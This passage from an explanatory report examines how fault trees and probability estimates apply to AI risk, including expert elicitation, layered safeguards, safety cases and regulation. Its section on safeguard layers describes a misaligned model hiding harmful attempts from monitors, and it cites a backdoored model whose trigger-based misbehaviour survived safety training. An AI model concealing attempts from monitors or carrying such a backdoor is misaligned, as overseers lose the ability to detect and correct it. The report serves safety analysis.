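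Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose one of nine likelihood levels, from odds between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion, and one of six severity levels, instead of giving exact probabilities. To cover that range, most of the likelihood levels have to span at least a factor of ten. This avoids false precision in the individual steps, but the uncertainty still multiplies. If an assessor knows the probability of each of three steps only to within a range spanning a factor of ten, their product could lie anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 1,000.

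The final report card gives the highest risk level found in each area, so that milder scenarios do not dilute it. This makes the worst scenario easy to see but leaves out the number of scenarios. Suppose an AI could cause the same severe harm in 50 independent ways, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. An OR gate gives a total of almost 5%, while the highest single value is 0.1%. The report card therefore does not give the probability of a top event.

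Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, rejects fault trees for AI altogether. Khlaaf argues that a method made for random component failures will not uncover the design mistakes that make software fail. She recommends methods that assess the whole system, such as the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E, and wants developers to define the conditions in which an AI system is meant to operate.

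The objection is much stronger for general-purpose AI than for a camera model, which has a meaningful miss rate because the scenes it processes vary at random. Khlaaf notes that general-purpose models have no defined operating conditions and too many possible uses to assess each one. An analyst can't average a failure rate over an unspecified mix of uses. Analyzing a single use, such as an agent that maintains a company's servers, partly solves this problem, but a company that releases a model to everyone can't narrow the analysis that way.

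More data is available for modeling AI-assisted cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues (2025) that starts from historical records of attacks. Experts use an AI's scores on tests of hacking skill to estimate how much the AI would change each part of the scenario, including the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage. A computer then samples from the estimated ranges, much as in the braking example, and calculates a range for the expected annual damage.

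| Approach | Source of the numbers | Width of the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | None | No probabilities |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Tests, monitoring, theory and expert judgement | Mostly a factor of ten or more for each estimate |
| Khlaaf, in an example about biased output | Assessor's choice of category | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 |
| Murray and colleagues | Attack records, and experts' interpretation of test scores | Depends on the experts' ranges |

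Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their estimates as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. If an attack has five steps and an AI has an even chance of mastering each, the chance that it masters all five is about 3% if the steps are independent, but 50% if the same underlying ability determines them all. Modelling the dependence is laborious because ten estimates form 45 pairs.

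### Asking experts about events without precedent

Most of these methods fill their gaps with expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgements as probabilities. In the procedure that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted from the Delphi technique, assessors first make their own estimates. If the estimates differ greatly, the assessors compare their reasons and revise their estimates. The team then adopts the highest remaining estimate to avoid underestimating the risk. This makes the result too pessimistic to use as a best guess when comparing the harms and benefits of a release.

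Other teams combine the estimates, and their method can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of 1 in 10 and another gives it 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 20. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 1,000. Neither method is always right, so a report should include the separate estimates as well as the combined one.

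Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found that people who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are rare. Skilled general forecasters might replace some of them, but it is unclear whether they could judge how much an AI helps with one technical step of an attack. Some researchers instead prompt language models to answer as experts. This is cheap, and some studies found that the models' estimates correlate closely with people's. But the answers vary between models, and an AI would be helping to assess the risk from AI. Since language models often make the same mistakes, agreement among five of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts.

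Experts also need evidence for their judgements. Incident reports often omit whether AI was involved, and companies may not publicise their failures. Capability tests show that a model can do something, not how often anyone will use it to cause harm. As attackers adopt AI, records of attacks without it will also become scarce, so researchers may have to recruit people and measure how much AI helps them.

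The largest difficulty is checking the models' results. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes in these models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Analysts can still test parts of a model and vary its inputs to see whether its conclusions change. A model that passes these tests is consistent but may still be wrong.

### Safeguards as layers

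Developers combine safeguards because they do not trust any single one. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was strengthening alignment, monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Alignment training should keep a model from attempting harm, monitoring should catch an attempt, and containment should stop the model from reaching anything important. A fault tree represents this with an AND gate, because harm occurs only if all three fail.

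Suppose alignment training fails on 1 in 100 risky tasks, the monitor misses 1 in 10 ordinary attempts at harm, and containment fails against 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, harm occurs on 1 in 100,000 risky tasks. But a model that attempts harm may also hide the attempt. If the monitor then misses half of the real attempts, and containment fails against 1 in 5 of those it misses, harm occurs on 1 in 1,000 risky tasks. Engineers should therefore test monitoring and containment with models that are trying to defeat them, and can deliberately train a model to misbehave for this purpose.

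Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. They imagine ten techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they always coincide.

As with the car's detectors, a few shared causes remove most of the benefit of extra layers. With a beta factor of 0.1, the probability that all ten techniques fail together is 0.01, compared with 0.0107 for only three. An independent technique can reduce risk more than a more reliable one whose failures overlap with the existing safeguard's. If the existing safeguard fails with a probability of 0.1, adding a technique that fails in half of those cases and no others lowers the probability that both fail to 0.05. Adding an independent technique that fails four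 times as often, with a probability of 0.2, lowers it to 0.02.

Dung and Mai checked seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The techniques include learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers' unwillingness to accept the drawbacks of safety, often lower performance. That unwillingness could lead a company to weaken several safeguards at once. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of the conditions threaten more than one technique, though the techniques also differ notably.

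Their analysis is theoretical and does not provide a beta factor. They count a condition as a failure mode if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques can share a failure mode and still rarely fail together. As an example of joint failure, they cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to misbehave whenever its instructions contained a certain trigger and found that three standard kinds of safety training together did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that layers can share a weakness but does not measure how often they do.

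A developer also could not combine all seven techniques, because some assume different ways of building an AI. Dung and Mai did not include monitoring and other controls outside the model in their comparison, but they consider them promising additions because they work so differently. This supports OpenAI's combination, as long as the monitor does not share the weaknesses of the model it monitors.

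A layer can also miss a failure because nobody thought to test for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, although it had been through the company's existing tests. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A fault tree drawn before the trial would probably have left out these failures too. Trials like this can reveal basic events missing from the tree, provided each failure does little harm the first time it occurs.

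Developers can present the evidence for their safeguards in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) depends on four claims: training has come close to a stable outcome, the AI then makes few mistakes, its error rate will not rise too far during use, and mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm. The argument fails if any one of these is false, so their failures belong under an OR gate, whereas the failures of stacked safeguards belong under an AND gate. If each claim had an independent 10% chance of being false, the argument would have a 34% chance of failing. This is not the probability of an accident, because the system may be safe even if the argument fails.

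### What governments and developers ask for

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models should model and estimate systemic risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts do not agree on which methods qualify. A developer could use a fault tree to meet this provision but could also choose another method.

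California's law comes closer to specifying a top event. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An analyst would still have to specify the system, the period and the kind of accident, but these thresholds are much clearer than "global catastrophe". New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report critical safety incidents, and those reports could eventually provide some of the missing data.

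OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, and draws on standards such as ISO 42001. Khlaaf classes ISO 42001 as risk management, which organises how a company handles risks, rather than risk assessment, which works out the risks of a particular system. Following the standard would therefore not give OpenAI the probability of a top event.

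Developers' frameworks generally set capability levels at which the company must add safeguards or stop. Jackson and colleagues find that these levels are largely qualitative, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons. To use such a phrase in a fault tree, an analyst would first have to decide how much help counts and how often it would lead to an attack. This evidence does not show whether any developer has drawn a fault tree for its own models.

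### Whether guessed probabilities help

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that rough numbers are better than unexamined intuition, especially when the stakes are high. If an event would kill a million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected loss is 100 lives. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, an expected loss of ten lives may justify an expensive safeguard. The assessors must also write down their assumptions, so others can challenge a particular step instead of the whole conclusion.

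Jackson and colleagues add that models can give different estimates of a risk and still show that the same measure would reduce it most. Sometimes the tree alone shows how measures compare, without any numbers. In Barrett and Baum's tree, halving the probability of any of the six conditions halves the probability of the catastrophe, provided the others do not change. A funder should therefore ask which condition's probability would be cheapest to halve rather than which condition is most likely. Below an OR gate, the guessed probabilities matter more, because restricting brain emulation, for example, would achieve little if nearly all of the risk came from other kinds of seed AI.

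Participants in the workshop warned, however, that a detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when its inputs are poor. The Therac-25's fault tree, which used figures that nobody had justified, had this effect. A fault tree based on guesses may be even more persuasive when it covers a catastrophe, because people have no ordinary experience to check it against. The workshop also concluded that many current methods may give only a lower limit on the risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios.

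The numbers are therefore more useful for comparing safeguards than for showing that a system is safe enough. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and experts' estimates for the scenarios in the tree range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. The developer cannot claim to meet the limit by picking a low estimate, and scenarios missing from the tree could only raise the total. The regulator would have good reason to block the release if even the lowest credible estimate were above the limit, but an estimate below the limit would not be enough to approve it.
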